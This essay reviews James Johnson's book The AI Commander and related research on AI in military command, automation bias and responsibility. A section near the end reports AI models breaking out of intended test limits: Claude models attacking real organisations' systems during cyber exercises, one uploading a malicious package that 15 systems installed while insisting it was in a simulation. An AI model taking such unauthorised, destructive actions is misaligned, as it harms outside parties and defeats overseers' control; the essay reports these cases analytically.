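# James Johnson's The AI Commander: the case against handing military command decisions to machines

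## The book, its central claim and its reception

James Johnson's *The AI Commander: Centaur Teaming, Command, and Ethical Dilemmas* is about military command as armed forces give part of their decision-making to artificial intelligence (AI). Oxford University Press published the 230-page hardback on 11 January 2024. Johnson expects AI to become a strategic actor in war rather than remain a neutral instrument in the hands of commanders, but he denies that it can replace human judgment in command.

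Johnson is a senior lecturer at the University of Aberdeen, where he directs Strategic Studies. He became an academic after twenty years in finance, according to *OE in high places*, published by his old school, QE Barnet. He has also written books on AI and future warfare and on AI and nuclear weapons. He advises the US Department of Defense, the UK Ministry of Defence and NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, according to his University of Aberdeen profile.

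The book has an introduction on "centaur warfighting", five chapters, and a conclusion titled "No magic bullets". The first chapter, "The AI commander problem", sets out the main thesis. The second is about anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits to machines. The third, "Tactical generals and strategic corporals", discusses senior officers who use live data to direct small units from afar and junior leaders whose local decisions can have strategic effects. The fourth is about brinkmanship between armed rivals, and the fifth is about counterfactuals (invented but plausible scenarios).

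Johnson had discussed most of this material in articles before the book appeared. The first chapter shares its title with *The AI Commander Problem* (2023), from the *Journal of Military Ethics*. The second covers the same subject as *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds* (2023). The officers of the third chapter appear in the last section of *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), which is built around a well-known model of decision-making as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (2023) is the closest match for the fourth chapter. The fifth corresponds more loosely to an imagined war over Taiwan in a 2023 article for the European Leadership Network, a security think tank.

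These pairings are inferences from titles and subjects, but there is firmer evidence for one of the articles. William Barry and Aaron Wilcox, in the Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur*, quote a sentence from the book about the biases that designers of algorithms cannot foresee, and nearly the same sentence appears in the 2022 article. Johnson evidently reused some of that text, though the match doesn't show which chapter it went into. The articles are a reasonable guide to what he argues in the book and a less certain guide to his wording.

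### Command, centaurs and loops

In 2022, Johnson defined command and control as "the authority and direction assigned to a commander". Soldiers also use the phrase for the staffs, networks and procedures a commander uses to exercise that authority.

The centaur in the book's subtitle refers to humans and AI systems working as one unit under human direction, an image popularised by the American defence analyst Paul Scharre. Alexander (2025), in *Conscientious Centaurs*, describes the hoped-for division of labour, in which the machine contributes precision and the human contributes awareness of the situation. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, dispute Scharre's forecast and expect teams in which the AI directs and humans carry out the work, which they liken to the minotaur, with its animal head on a human body. Although Johnson uses the centaur in his subtitle, his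 argument gives a good deal of support to Sparrow and Henschke's view.

Two kinds of system come up often in this debate. A decision-support system analyses information or recommends an action, and a human formally decides. An autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without a final human judgment. In *AI for Military Decision-Making*, Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) explain that commanders want decision-support systems because, at the operational level of war, where officers plan and run campaigns, they must combine a great deal of information quickly before making life-and-death choices.

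Writers on autonomous weapons describe human control by where a person stands relative to a decision "loop". With a human *in* the loop, the system cannot attack until somebody approves. With a human *on* the loop, it attacks by itself while somebody watches and can stop it. With the human *out* of the loop, nobody supervises the particular attack. A heading in Johnson's European Leadership Network article calls the choice between "in" and "off" the loop a false dichotomy, and a question in the 2022 article shows why he might think so: if an officer approves a strike based on data that algorithms have gathered, filtered and interpreted, how much more human agency does that decision contain than one the machine carries out alone?

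The question is a good one, but it makes it easy to confuse one kind of system with another. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), which takes the military as its case study, objects that most critics target "AI" in general, although the word covers many systems with different tasks and limitations. The objection applies to Oxford University Press's summary of Johnson's book. The summary asks whether autonomous weapons will come to make strategic decisions, but answers with a claim about AI as a multiplier of human cognition, which is the purpose of decision-support systems.

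### Between two camps

Johnson places himself between two schools of thought, which he describes in the European Leadership Network article. People in the first expect computers to make war safer and more humane by improving precision, speed and reliability and by making up for soldiers' mental and physical weaknesses. One of them is the roboticist Ronald Arkin, whom Johnson quotes in his article on anthropomorphism. Arkin said in 2009 that he was convinced battlefield robots could behave more ethically than human soldiers.

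People in the second school reply that autonomous weapons lack common sense in unfamiliar situations and cannot bear moral responsibility for killing. They want the whole project abandoned. Human Rights Watch has campaigned for a ban on such weapons since 2012.

Johnson grants merit to both schools and wants people to judge autonomous weapons by the circumstances in which forces are likely to use them. He disagrees with the abolitionists because he considers the drive to join AI to military power "irreversible". He asserts this more than he argues for it, and it is disputable, since states have renounced weapons before, including biological ones. He also disagrees with the optimists, holding that machines cannot reliably complement humans in command-and-control decisions, let alone replace them. This second claim is unusually strong, because many sceptics would keep AI out of decisions to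 fire but welcome its use in staff work, where Johnson also doubts its reliability.

### The AI commander problem

In his 2022 article, Johnson worries that if armed forces automate the decision-making loop, AI will become "a de facto strategic actor in war". He calls this the AI commander problem. The steps between automation and that outcome are spread through the article, each leading to the next.

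Johnson's argument begins with speed. He points to a 2022 US Department of Defense plan to use AI to make the American decision cycle faster than an adversary's, and to writers in the Chinese army's newspaper who expect AI to automate the decision cycle. Neither side wants to be slower, so both have a motive to automate before they understand the consequences.

Johnson also considers how AI affects the people who remain in charge. No commander can read everything that modern sensors collect, so software selects what to show. Johnson draws on the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that a system that selects what people see, without disclosing what it has left out, has power over their "cognitive intake". Time pressure adds to that power, because people under stress are more inclined to defer to a machine. Johnson expects the nominal division between machine prediction and human judgment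 to blur until nobody can tell where one ends and the other begins.

Finally, Johnson concludes that because tactical choices can have strategic effects, confining automation to the tactical level will do little to contain its strategic consequences. AI would then influence the course of a war even though no government had appointed it to command.

The last of these steps is the most open to challenge, because influence is not the same as agency. A faulty map also shapes what a general sees and chooses, but nobody calls it an actor. Johnson needs a feature that distinguishes the software from a map, and the best candidate is that it makes a fresh selection in every situation by a process its user cannot inspect. "Actor" is still an awkward word for him, because he warns in *Finding AI Faces* that people who describe machines in human terms credit them with agency they do not have.

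Johnson also does not say whose choice he means when he writes that AI will acquire this role "either by conscious choice or perhaps inadvertently". The sensible reading is that governments and armed forces choose, in which case the problem arises whether or not anyone intends it.

### Three meanings of "strategic actor"

"Strategic actor" could mean a machine that decides alone. The publisher's summary of *The AI Commander* raises this possibility in a question about whether autonomous weapons will become "the owners of those decisions", and the Taiwan scenario includes drones that attack without any human input. If this were the only danger, requiring a human to approve every attack would remove it.

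It could also mean a machine that steers a decision a human formally makes. Requiring human approval achieves little in this case, because the machine has shaped the approver's view. Barry and Wilcox give the example of Lavender, an Israeli system that produced target lists during the war in Gaza. Its designers intended humans to oversee it, but in Barry and Wilcox's account it became a means of handing the decision to the machine.

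The phrase could also mean a machine whose behaviour an adversary must take into account. A rival who sees a drone swarm turn towards a carrier has to guess whether a government ordered the move, and will act on that guess. This third danger depends on what the other side believes, so a state could face it even with firm control of its own systems.

Johnson's text supports the second reading best. The publisher's summary says that AI cannot be a merely "passive and neutral" multiplier of human cognition, which is a claim about how machines affect human thought. The 2022 article explains how this happens in its passages on filtered information and on the blurred line between prediction and judgment. Johnson treats a machine that decides alone mainly as the possible end of a gradual process, and he discusses the adversary's view chiefly in his writing on crises. *Can AI behave ethically during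 military crises?* (Johnson, 2026) has the same emphasis. It is about decision-support systems, which he calls "active participants in an evolving decision ecology". "Participant" is a more modest term than the "commander" of the book's title, and it fits his evidence better.

### Can AI replace commanders, and should it?

Johnson also asks in the book whether AI-powered systems can replace human commanders and whether they should, two questions that readers can easily confuse. The first is about capability, so its answer can change as the technology does. Johnson's "no" in the 2022 article applies explicitly to "narrow" AI, systems built for particular tasks. He accepts in the article's conclusion that an artificial general intelligence, a system with human-level abilities in every area, would be able to complete the entire decision cycle without human help. His "no" therefore depends on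 AI remaining narrow, and each advance in AI makes that condition less secure.

The second question is who may decide to kill and who answers for it afterwards, and it would remain even if a machine commanded brilliantly. Johnson is more tentative here than the book's title suggests. He calls automating the decision loop "a bad idea", but also writes that it is an open question whether handing hard moral decisions to machines is immoral or defensible on grounds of military need. His case relies largely on his answer to the first question, because if machines cannot command well, there is little need to ask whether they should be allowed to.

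Johnson does not think anyone can avoid the AI commander problem completely. To reduce it, he proposes measures including thorough testing, clear protocols for different situations, and limits on the authority of AI systems, with human operators overseeing and approving their decisions. Human approval is hard to reconcile with his diagnosis, because if machines shape what the operator sees, the operator's approval is part of the problem. He does not explain in the article how to keep that approval independent.

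### Endorsements and later use

Four people praised the book in endorsements that the publisher carries with its description:

- Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, singled out the treatment of nuclear deterrence and the use of counterfactual thought experiments to test leaders' decisions.
- R. S. Panwar, a retired Indian Army general, valued the attention to psychology, above all to anthropomorphism and its inverse, the dehumanising of war.
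- Scharre commended a "human-centric" account that goes beyond simplistic positions, and summed up its thesis: AI agents will become strategic actors but are no replacement for human judgment in command.
- Andrew Futter, a professor of international politics at the University of Leicester, called the book balanced amid the hype about AI.

Publishers solicit endorsements to sell books and print only favourable ones, so these don't count as independent reviews. Two of them also come from people close to the work, since Scharre popularised the concept in the book's subtitle and Johnson holds an honorary fellowship at Futter's university. No signed review in a journal of strategy, ethics or international relations had come to light by December 2026.

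Later writers have used the book more than they have argued with it. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), on trust in opaque autonomous systems, lists it in its references. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, in the *Defence Horizon Journal*, takes up the 2022 article's claim that AI makes human decision-makers more important.

Barry and Wilcox, who teach at the US Army War College, make the fullest use of Johnson's work. They cite his point that humans can reason out explanations for things they have never encountered, and conclude that humans and AI should work as a pair at the strategic level. Their conclusion is more favorable to AI than Johnson's in 2022, when he doubted that AI could reliably complement human understanding of the strategic environment.

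Barry and Wilcox also come closest to challenging Johnson directly, by contrasting him with two War College colleagues, Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, who think human intuition will probably limit what machines could achieve. In a series on AI and national security, Hill and Gerras also ask whether an AI built to minimise human risk might decide about nuclear weapons more compassionately than a human leader assisted by AI. Barry and Wilcox accept that their colleagues may be right below the strategic level. At the strategic level, they reply that violence, enmity and hatred are part of the insight a strategist needs, but they do not show that these passions lead to better decisions.

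## Why Johnson thinks command judgment cannot be automated

Johnson objects to an automated commander mainly because he doubts that machines can grasp what information means in a war, though he accepts in his 2022 article that they process it faster than any human staff. He bases this argument on the work of John Boyd, a US Air Force pilot and strategist who developed his model of decision-making to explain air combat.

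### Boyd's loop

Boyd's model is the OODA loop, short for observe, orient, decide and act. A pilot sees a glint in the distance (observe), works out whether it is an enemy aircraft and what it is likely to do (orient), chooses to climb or turn (decide), and moves the controls (act). The move changes the situation, and the cycle starts again. In the simple version of the loop, the steps repeat in this order, and the usual lesson is to complete them faster than the enemy.

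On that version, automation appears to have only benefits. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* describes a use for AI at every step. AI can filter sensor data, highlight correlations, suggest probable developments, simulate possible courses of action, and control weapons that react in milliseconds.

Boyd's full version, which he presented in 1995, has orientation at the centre and feedback between the stages. Orientation combines cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experience and new information. Boyd wrote that it "shapes the way we observe, the way we decide, the way we act". Two officers watching the same footage of trucks moving towards a border can therefore disagree about whether it shows an invasion or an annual exercise. If a force misreads the footage, moving faster only makes it act on its mistake sooner. This is why Johnson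 emphasises orientation and criticises armed forces for their preoccupation with speed.

Johnson acknowledges that critics find Boyd's loop simplistic, unoriginal, hard to test and of little use beyond air combat. He replies that Boyd meant it as an analogy for how commanders and organisations adapt, not as a tested theory. That is a fair defence of Boyd, but it limits how far the loop can support Johnson's argument. The analogy shows where understanding enters a decision, but not whether only a human can supply it.

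### Genius, friction and an enemy who reacts

Johnson also draws on the Prussian war theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who used "friction" for the accidents, delays and misunderstandings that make simple things difficult in war, and "genius" for the qualities that let a commander act well despite them. One such quality is *coup d'œil*, the quick recognition of a truth that most people would reach only after long study. Johnson treats genius as the contextual understanding that Boyd called orientation.

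Software can increase friction as well as reduce it. Johnson expects algorithms trained on fixed datasets to perform badly at tasks such as tracking insurgents, whose behaviour keeps changing. He also expects tools meant to provide certainty to create new problems of accountability, security and compatibility between systems.

Johnson also draws on Clausewitz's remark that in war "the will is directed at an animate object that reacts". He infers that inanimate machines cannot predict outcomes in such an environment. For example, an army that learns its opponent's software looks for tanks in columns will stop driving them in columns. But a reacting enemy is unpredictable to human commanders too, and Johnson claims only that they have "a sporting chance" of judging clearly. He still has to show that humans handle the unfamiliar better than machines do.

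### The argument in premises

Johnson spreads that argument over several sections of the article. Put in order, it has five premises:

1. War is non-linear. Effects are out of proportion to causes, so a minor incident can change a campaign.
2. The enemy, unlike an opponent in chess, can change the rules or invent new ones.
3. Relevant data are scarce, above all on nuclear war, where a system would have to learn from simulations.
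4. Machine learning extrapolates from past data, so it becomes less reliable as the present departs from the past.
5. Humans can infer the best explanation of something they have never met before.

Johnson concludes that commanders cannot rely on machines to understand the strategic environment, or to make the judgments that depend on understanding it.

The contrast between machine and human reasoning depends on different kinds of inference, and the article gets one of them backwards. It defines induction as "inference from general rules", which is deduction, and Johnson repeats the definition in a shorter version for CSIS, a Washington think tank. Induction goes from particular cases to a general rule or a forecast. For example, if a supply convoy has stopped at dusk on thirty evenings, it will probably stop at dusk tonight. Abduction is inference to the best explanation, and it starts from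 something surprising. If the convoy instead drives on in the dark with its lights off, an officer could infer that the enemy plans to attack at dawn, because that would explain the change.

The slip matters little, since Johnson elsewhere correctly describes machine learning as statistical prediction from training data. He argues that machines can reason only by induction, while humans can also reason by abduction.

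### Why tactical limits would not hold

Johnson doubts that an army could automate small decisions and still leave strategy to people. He distinguishes prediction, which means analysing data to fill in what is missing, from judgment, which means deciding what to do about it. The two are hard to separate in one of his examples, an AI assistant for battlefield triage that NATO's Allied Command Transformation was working on with Johns Hopkins University. Estimating a casualty's chance of survival is prediction, but if the tool also ranks the wounded, its ranking determines whether a badly hurt civilian waits behind a soldier, which is a matter of judgment.

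Johnson thinks training, wargames and careful recruitment could help maintain the boundary, but he expects it to erode under time pressure, competition with rivals, politicised intelligence, and disagreement among allies and adversaries about risk and escalation. His claim that tactical decisions "invariably" have strategic effects is too strong, because most patrols change nothing outside their own area. He needs only the weaker claim that nobody can tell beforehand which patrols will have strategic effects.

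Johnson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow to explain how small failures spread. Perrow classified organisations by how their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. In a linear system the interactions are regular and easy to follow, while in a complex one the parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw. A loosely coupled organisation, such as a university, has time to notice an error and recover, whereas in a tightly coupled one each event quickly sets off the next. Complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, but tightly coupled systems need fast central control. These needs conflict in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled.

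Johnson considers machine-learning algorithms tightly coupled, and expects that when many of them interact in war, they will cause accidents nobody can anticipate. But coupling depends on how an organisation uses its software. People have hours to catch an error when a program summarises intelligence for a morning briefing, but may have only seconds when the same program is connected to an air-defence battery. Armed forces can therefore partly choose how much of the danger Perrow describes to accept.

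Perrow's view is also hard to reconcile with Johnson's remedy, which is to protect junior leaders' freedom to act. Johnson reports that Perrow rejected decentralised decision-making as an answer for complex, tightly coupled systems. If Perrow is right, making these systems less tightly coupled matters more than giving the officers who work in them more freedom.

### Strategic corporals and tactical generals

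Johnson wants to protect the freedom called mission command, in which a senior officer sets the aim and a junior officer chooses how to achieve it. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* quotes NATO's definition, "centralised, clear intent with decentralised execution". The arrangement depends on mutual trust and on information travelling both up and down the chain of command.

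Charles Krulak, a US Marine Corps general (Johnson's article places him in the Army), coined the term "strategic corporal" in the late 1990s. AI can give these junior leaders terrain models, drone imagery and intelligence in the field, but it also adds to their work. In the middle of a fight, they must judge whether a prediction is reliable, whether acting on it would be right and whether the system needs adjusting. Johnson doubts that training will produce enough people who are military, political and technological "geniuses" at once. He fears that some will modify algorithms without permission or launch countermeasures that conflict with their government's aims.

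The tactical general has the opposite problem. Johnson accepts that watching a small unit through live data can help a senior commander take personal responsibility for a dangerous operation. But the more detail commanders see on the screen, the more tempted they are to interfere. If generals keep taking over, junior officers get little practice making hard decisions and may learn to follow orders without questioning them.

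The two pressures make each other worse. A general's interventions leave the corporal inexperienced, and the corporal must then decide alone if the enemy jams the link. Headquarters also hears less from the people who can see the ground, so its decisions suffer. Johnson leaves open whether the two roles will conflict or complement each other, and he offers no evidence that AI has yet caused this damage. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* is more hopeful, suggesting that Western forces, with their tradition of delegation, could use AI to empower junior leaders instead of watching them. Much will depend on rules that commanders can write themselves, such as when a general may overrule a platoon leader.

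Johnson's example of a subordinate who resists is Stanislav Petrov, but Johnson gets some of the story wrong. He writes that in 1983 Petrov, an air force lieutenant, "overrode a nuclear launch directive" from a warning system that had mistaken reflected light for a missile. Petrov was a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet Air Defence Forces and the duty officer at the early-warning command centre, according to the US National Park Service. The system reported American launches and did not order a Soviet one. Petrov's orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. He had a hunch that the alarm was false and kept to it even when the computer reported four more missiles, according to Physics Today.

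The corrected story is poor evidence about junior officers defying orders to attack, because Petrov had received none. It is better evidence of the human role in orientation, because Petrov rejected the machine's interpretation of what the sensors had observed.

Johnson describes his other case in one sentence of a note. In 2003, he writes, a Patriot missile battery's automated system misidentified a friendly aircraft as an adversary, and its operators failed to correct the error, which led to the death of a US F-18 pilot. He uses the case to show why tactical units must verify what machines tell them. But by his account, the operators were in a position to verify the identification and didn't, so the case also counts against relying on human supervision as the safeguard.

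### What newer AI changes

In the 2022 article, Johnson repeatedly describes narrow AI as algorithms that are static, pre-defined and isolated from their surroundings. Only some of his premises depend on that description. Better software will not stop the enemy from reacting, supply records of a nuclear war that never happened, or remove the danger of tightly coupled systems. But the evidence on whether machines can do more than repeat past patterns has changed since 2022.

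The strongest evidence against Johnson is a test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), described in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI hardened a simulated company network, planted no route into it, and told OpenAI models only to recover the password hash of an administrator account. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all eleven that finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

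How the models succeeded matters more here than their score. The institute, quoted in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), says they "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built their own tools. Forming a hypothesis to explain an unfamiliar system and then testing it is very close to abduction, so Johnson's sharp line between inductive machines and abductive humans no longer holds.

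The test does not address Johnson's premise about the enemy, because the network had automated protection but no person or AI responding to the intrusion. Clausewitz contrasted war with work on matter that cannot fight back, and a network without active defenders fits that description. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended. The goal was narrow and fixed, whereas a commander often has to decide whether the goal still makes sense.

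In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic provided evidence for Johnson's view when it analysed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing its surroundings as a simulation, despite clear signs that they were real.

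Anthropic then showed the outputs from the incident, one at a time and without the preceding context, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. The model could interpret the evidence correctly, but during the task it interpreted the same evidence in whatever way let the task continue, which in Boyd's terms is a failure of orientation rather than observation.

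An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real. It wrongly concluded that the internet was a replica, and stopped attacking once it recognised the mistake. That may have been luck, because the attack continued in most of Anthropic's reruns from points in the same transcript. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

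Neither study involved military command, but together they suggest that Johnson's argument needs revising. Models can now produce and test new explanations, so his claim that they cannot is out of date. They still cannot be trusted to notice when they have misunderstood the kind of situation they are in. That is a serious fault in a commander, although the newer models' results give no reason to think it is permanent.

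*Synthesized Command & Control* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) proposes building a commander's intent and limits into AI systems, so that control doesn't depend on occasional human intervention. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead far less often when researchers added clues that an attack was unauthorised, which modestly supports the proposal. However, limits written in advance are weakest in the situation that worries Johnson most, when the commander's original intent no longer fits the circumstances.

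### AI on command staffs

Evidence from military staffs is thinner. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. Both used Donovan, Scale AI's planning tool, which ran on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. In a game about the Pacific, a team asked Donovan for a plan and received one that looked sound but ignored resource limits. The team saw the flaw thirty minutes into play, and one member still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

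In the other exercise, student strategists wrote policy proposals in response to a Chinese cyber-attack. They left out Taiwan, and Donovan did not mention it either. Wilcox and Metcalf take this as proof that generative AI cannot perform abduction. This is weak evidence, because the students also missed Taiwan, and a possible war over the island is a familiar subject in a language model's training data. Donovan failed to raise a familiar consideration that nobody had mentioned, which is different from being unable to explain something new.

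Wilcox and Metcalf report no scores from either exercise and call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential". The Pacific game illustrates Johnson's worry that a machine can steer a decision that humans formally make. But it can't show how often that happens, or whether the team would have stuck just as firmly to a flawed plan from a human colonel.

In *AI, Automation, and War* (2025), the sociologist Anthony King finds that armed forces mainly use AI to assist human judgment, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review*. His cases include planning software, the American targeting programme Project Maven and Israel's Lavender, and he likens AI planning tools to a digital map. StrategyPage's *Book Review* adds that King is looking about five years ahead and expects a human to still make the final decision.

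King's finding is evidence against the idea that machines will command alone, but weaker evidence against the AI commander problem, in which a human signs off on a decision that software has already shaped. King's account also weakens the assumption that AI makes war faster. In the battle for Bakhmut in Ukraine, constant surveillance slowed operations by making even small troop movements dangerous. A staff may still feel hurried when the front barely moves, but Johnson would have to show that separately.

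### Can AI complement a commander?

Johnson's claim that AI cannot reliably complement commanders is hard to reconcile with other parts of the 2022 article, which describe uses of AI that complement commanders in the ordinary sense of the word. He accepts that AI improves the speed and accuracy of some intelligence work, satellite navigation and logistics. He also sees ample potential for it to monitor many data feeds at once and pick out unexpected patterns, which he describes as integral to better command decisions.

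The passages are consistent only if Johnson means that AI can help with observation but that nobody should rely on it for orientation. Near the end of the article, he writes that AI can enhance the "observation" element of decision-making, which supports this reading. But that division is hard to keep in Boyd's full loop, because people's orientation affects what they observe, and what they observe changes their orientation. Software that selects what an officer sees therefore shapes the officer's orientation too. On his own reading of Boyd, Johnson can't fully reconcile welcoming AI's help with intelligence and insisting that machines stay out of orientation.

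## How working with machines changes trust and responsibility

Software can shape an officer's view of a battle only if the officer trusts it. Johnson traces some of that trust to anthropomorphism, which he explains in *Finding AI Faces* using a theory by the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues.

### Why soldiers might treat machines as people

According to Epley and colleagues, people are more likely to see a machine as human when they know a lot about how humans behave but little about how the machine works, when they need to explain or predict what it does, or when they lack human company and treat it as a substitute.

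Johnson expects all three conditions in teams of soldiers and AI agents. Designers give machines human-like features because people find such machines easier to accept and work with. Soldiers whose survival depends on the team have a strong reason to predict what its machines will do, and machine-learning software is too opaque for most of them to explain in technical terms. Fear and isolation also make soldiers want company. That last condition applies more to a lone operator at a remote post than to an infantry squad, whose members have each other.

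Alexander recounts reports that bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan gave their robots names and genders, mourned some of them with funeral-like rituals, and asked repairers to mend a damaged robot instead of replacing its parts. On rare occasions, operators put themselves in danger to protect a robot. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that soldiers can grow attached to a machine that looks nothing like a person.

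### From trust to blame

Johnson fears that seeing a machine as human makes soldiers careless. People who watch a machine work quickly and accurately tend to assume it is tactically competent too, and the more competent they think it is, the less they check it. If it fails, they can blame it. Johnson cites research showing that people are more willing to punish an agent they consider intelligent and conscious, and suggests that soldiers who hold a machine responsible may feel less responsible themselves.

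For example, software on a drone might label a van as a missile launcher. An operator who thinks of the software as an experienced colleague may not check a second camera angle. If the strike kills a family in the van, the operator can feel that the software made the decision.

People can become complacent about a machine even when it doesn't seem human. Johnson (2024), in *Is there a Human in the Machine?*, gives the example of drivers with anti-lock brakes, who drove faster and closer to the car in front. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, requires only a belief that the machine is usually right.

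The claim that working with machines weakens people's sense of responsibility is less certain, and Johnson has softened it. In the 2024 article he accepts that a human-like machine may even increase the responsibility that people assign to its designers and human teammates. Alexander goes further and argues that operators may become morally "enmeshed" with an autonomous weapon and feel guilt for killings they did not choose. He compares them to a truck driver in an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams. The driver kills a child through no fault of his own but still blames himself.

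Alexander offers this as theory, since no one has yet studied the operators of such weapons. The theory also concerns how people feel, which is a poor guide to who should be held responsible for a death, because an operator may feel intense guilt over a faulty system while the officials who approved it feel none.

### Dehumanising the enemy

Johnson also expects some soldiers to stop seeing the enemy as human, the reverse of anthropomorphising. He reasons that people are less inclined to see a mind in someone they have little need to understand or befriend. Power reduces that need, and he cites a study in which people in positions of power tended to treat subordinates as a means to an end. A soldier with a robot teammate might therefore come to value the robot above a human enemy, or use excessive violence against a much weaker opponent.

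In a footnote, Johnson reports an anonymous reviewer's objection that soldiers in all-human teams may also care more about their teammates than about the enemy. He answers that this is less troubling when the teammate is a person. Epley's theory poses another difficulty, since it implies that soldiers' strong need to predict what the enemy will do should make them more inclined to think about the enemy's mind. Johnson cites no study that measures whether attachment to a machine lowers anyone's regard for human opponents. He also mentions a simpler route to dehumanisation that requires no such attachment, in which software reduces people to data.

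Johnson acknowledges that he relies mainly on civilian research because few unclassified military studies exist, and he calls much of his discussion "conceptual and speculative". He says the evidence that anthropomorphism leads to riskier behaviour and accidents is anecdotal and does not justify a ban on human-like design.

He also argues that distance does not necessarily remove emotion. He points out that drone pilots often form deep emotional bonds with the people they target, and that many suffer lasting mental-health problems like those of soldiers in traditional combat. Alexander cites a comparison in which pilots of remote and crewed aircraft had similar rates of mental-health diagnoses. He also quotes a former commander of a drone wing who said the fighting was 18 inches away, not 8,000 miles.

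In the European Leadership Network article, Johnson uses the drone evidence to call the argument that autonomous weapons are wrong because they lack human emotions "empirically flawed." The evidence can't support that conclusion because it concerns human pilots who watch a target and then fire, and an autonomous weapon removes that person from the decision. Distress after a strike also doesn't show that emotion restrained anyone beforehand.

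### Do people defer to machines?

Experiments support Johnson's claim that people misplace trust in machines more than they support his explanation of why. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people played a drone operator. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could then change it before deciding whether to fire.

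When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases. Their accuracy was 72.1 per cent before they heard from the robot and 53.8 per cent after it disagreed. They deferred even though the robot had told them it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs.

A second experiment, with 423 people online, tested the effect of human-like design. Participants reversed their answers in 67.9 per cent of cases when a talking, gesturing humanoid disagreed, and in 65.1 per cent when a plain machine showed its verdict in a text box, a difference of 2.8 percentage points. Participants rated even the plain machine as somewhat human, so their own imagination may partly explain the reversals. The volunteers were civilians, and Holbrook and colleagues deliberately made the task ambiguous and did not try to reproduce real targeting.

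Knowledge of AI also matters, though more of it does not always make people more cautious. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. Most then received advice, right or wrong, from a human analyst or an algorithm, and could switch their answer. Among those advised by the algorithm, people with the least background in AI had a 20 per cent chance of switching, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most.

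Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as overconfidence among people who know a little. But they count every change of answer, including those from wrong to right, so their numbers are a better measure of how readily people follow an algorithm than of how often it misleads them.

Results from military samples are less worrying. According to Defense One (2026), West Point cadets were less than half as likely as the general public to trust a mistaken AI and scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces the abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, a study of 2,015 Israeli military personnel who used a replica of a real targeting system. The participants showed aversion to the algorithm rather than automation bias, especially when a strike threatened many civilians.

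Researchers writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), apparently about the same work, report that participants were more willing to approve strikes based on information from human intelligence officers than from the machine. More detailed information closed the gap. That is welcome if the system is right, but detail could also make a bad recommendation more persuasive.

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, criticises Johnson for assuming, in work published in 2022, that AI will automatically instil trust. In October 2023 Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about hypothetical systems with varying features. They placed more trust in AI that served non-lethal purposes, was precise, left humans some control and came under international oversight. But the survey measured attitudes, and people with sensible views about trust can still defer to a machine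 when they are tired or unsure.

Together, the experiments suggest that automation bias is a risk under particular conditions. Holbrook's participants deferred most when they were unsure of their own answer, and they never learned who had been right. Officers in a war will often be in that position. The Israeli personnel had to decide whether to approve a strike, and the prospect of civilian deaths gave them a reason to hesitate. Johnson's concern is justified, but he cannot assume that soldiers will generally defer.

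### Could a machine be more ethical than a soldier?

In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), Arkin argues that robots, unlike human soldiers, would not act from fear, anger or revenge, and would have no need to shoot first to save themselves. In his view, they would only have to break the laws of war less often than soldiers do.

Johnson replies that this confuses machines that behave ethically with people who use machines ethically. In the European Leadership Network article, he adds that coding ethics into weapons spreads responsibility to the technology and smooths over moral conflicts without resolving them.

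The law on civilian harm requires an attacker to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, but no treaty sets how many civilian deaths destroying a bridge can justify. A commander makes that judgment for a particular bridge and can explain it afterwards, whereas an engineer who writes a threshold into software makes it for every bridge in advance. After a disaster, the engineer, the commander and the ministry can each blame someone else. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from a US defence institute in Hawaii, similarly warns against reducing ethics to technical compliance, since every option open to a commander, including restraint, may do harm.

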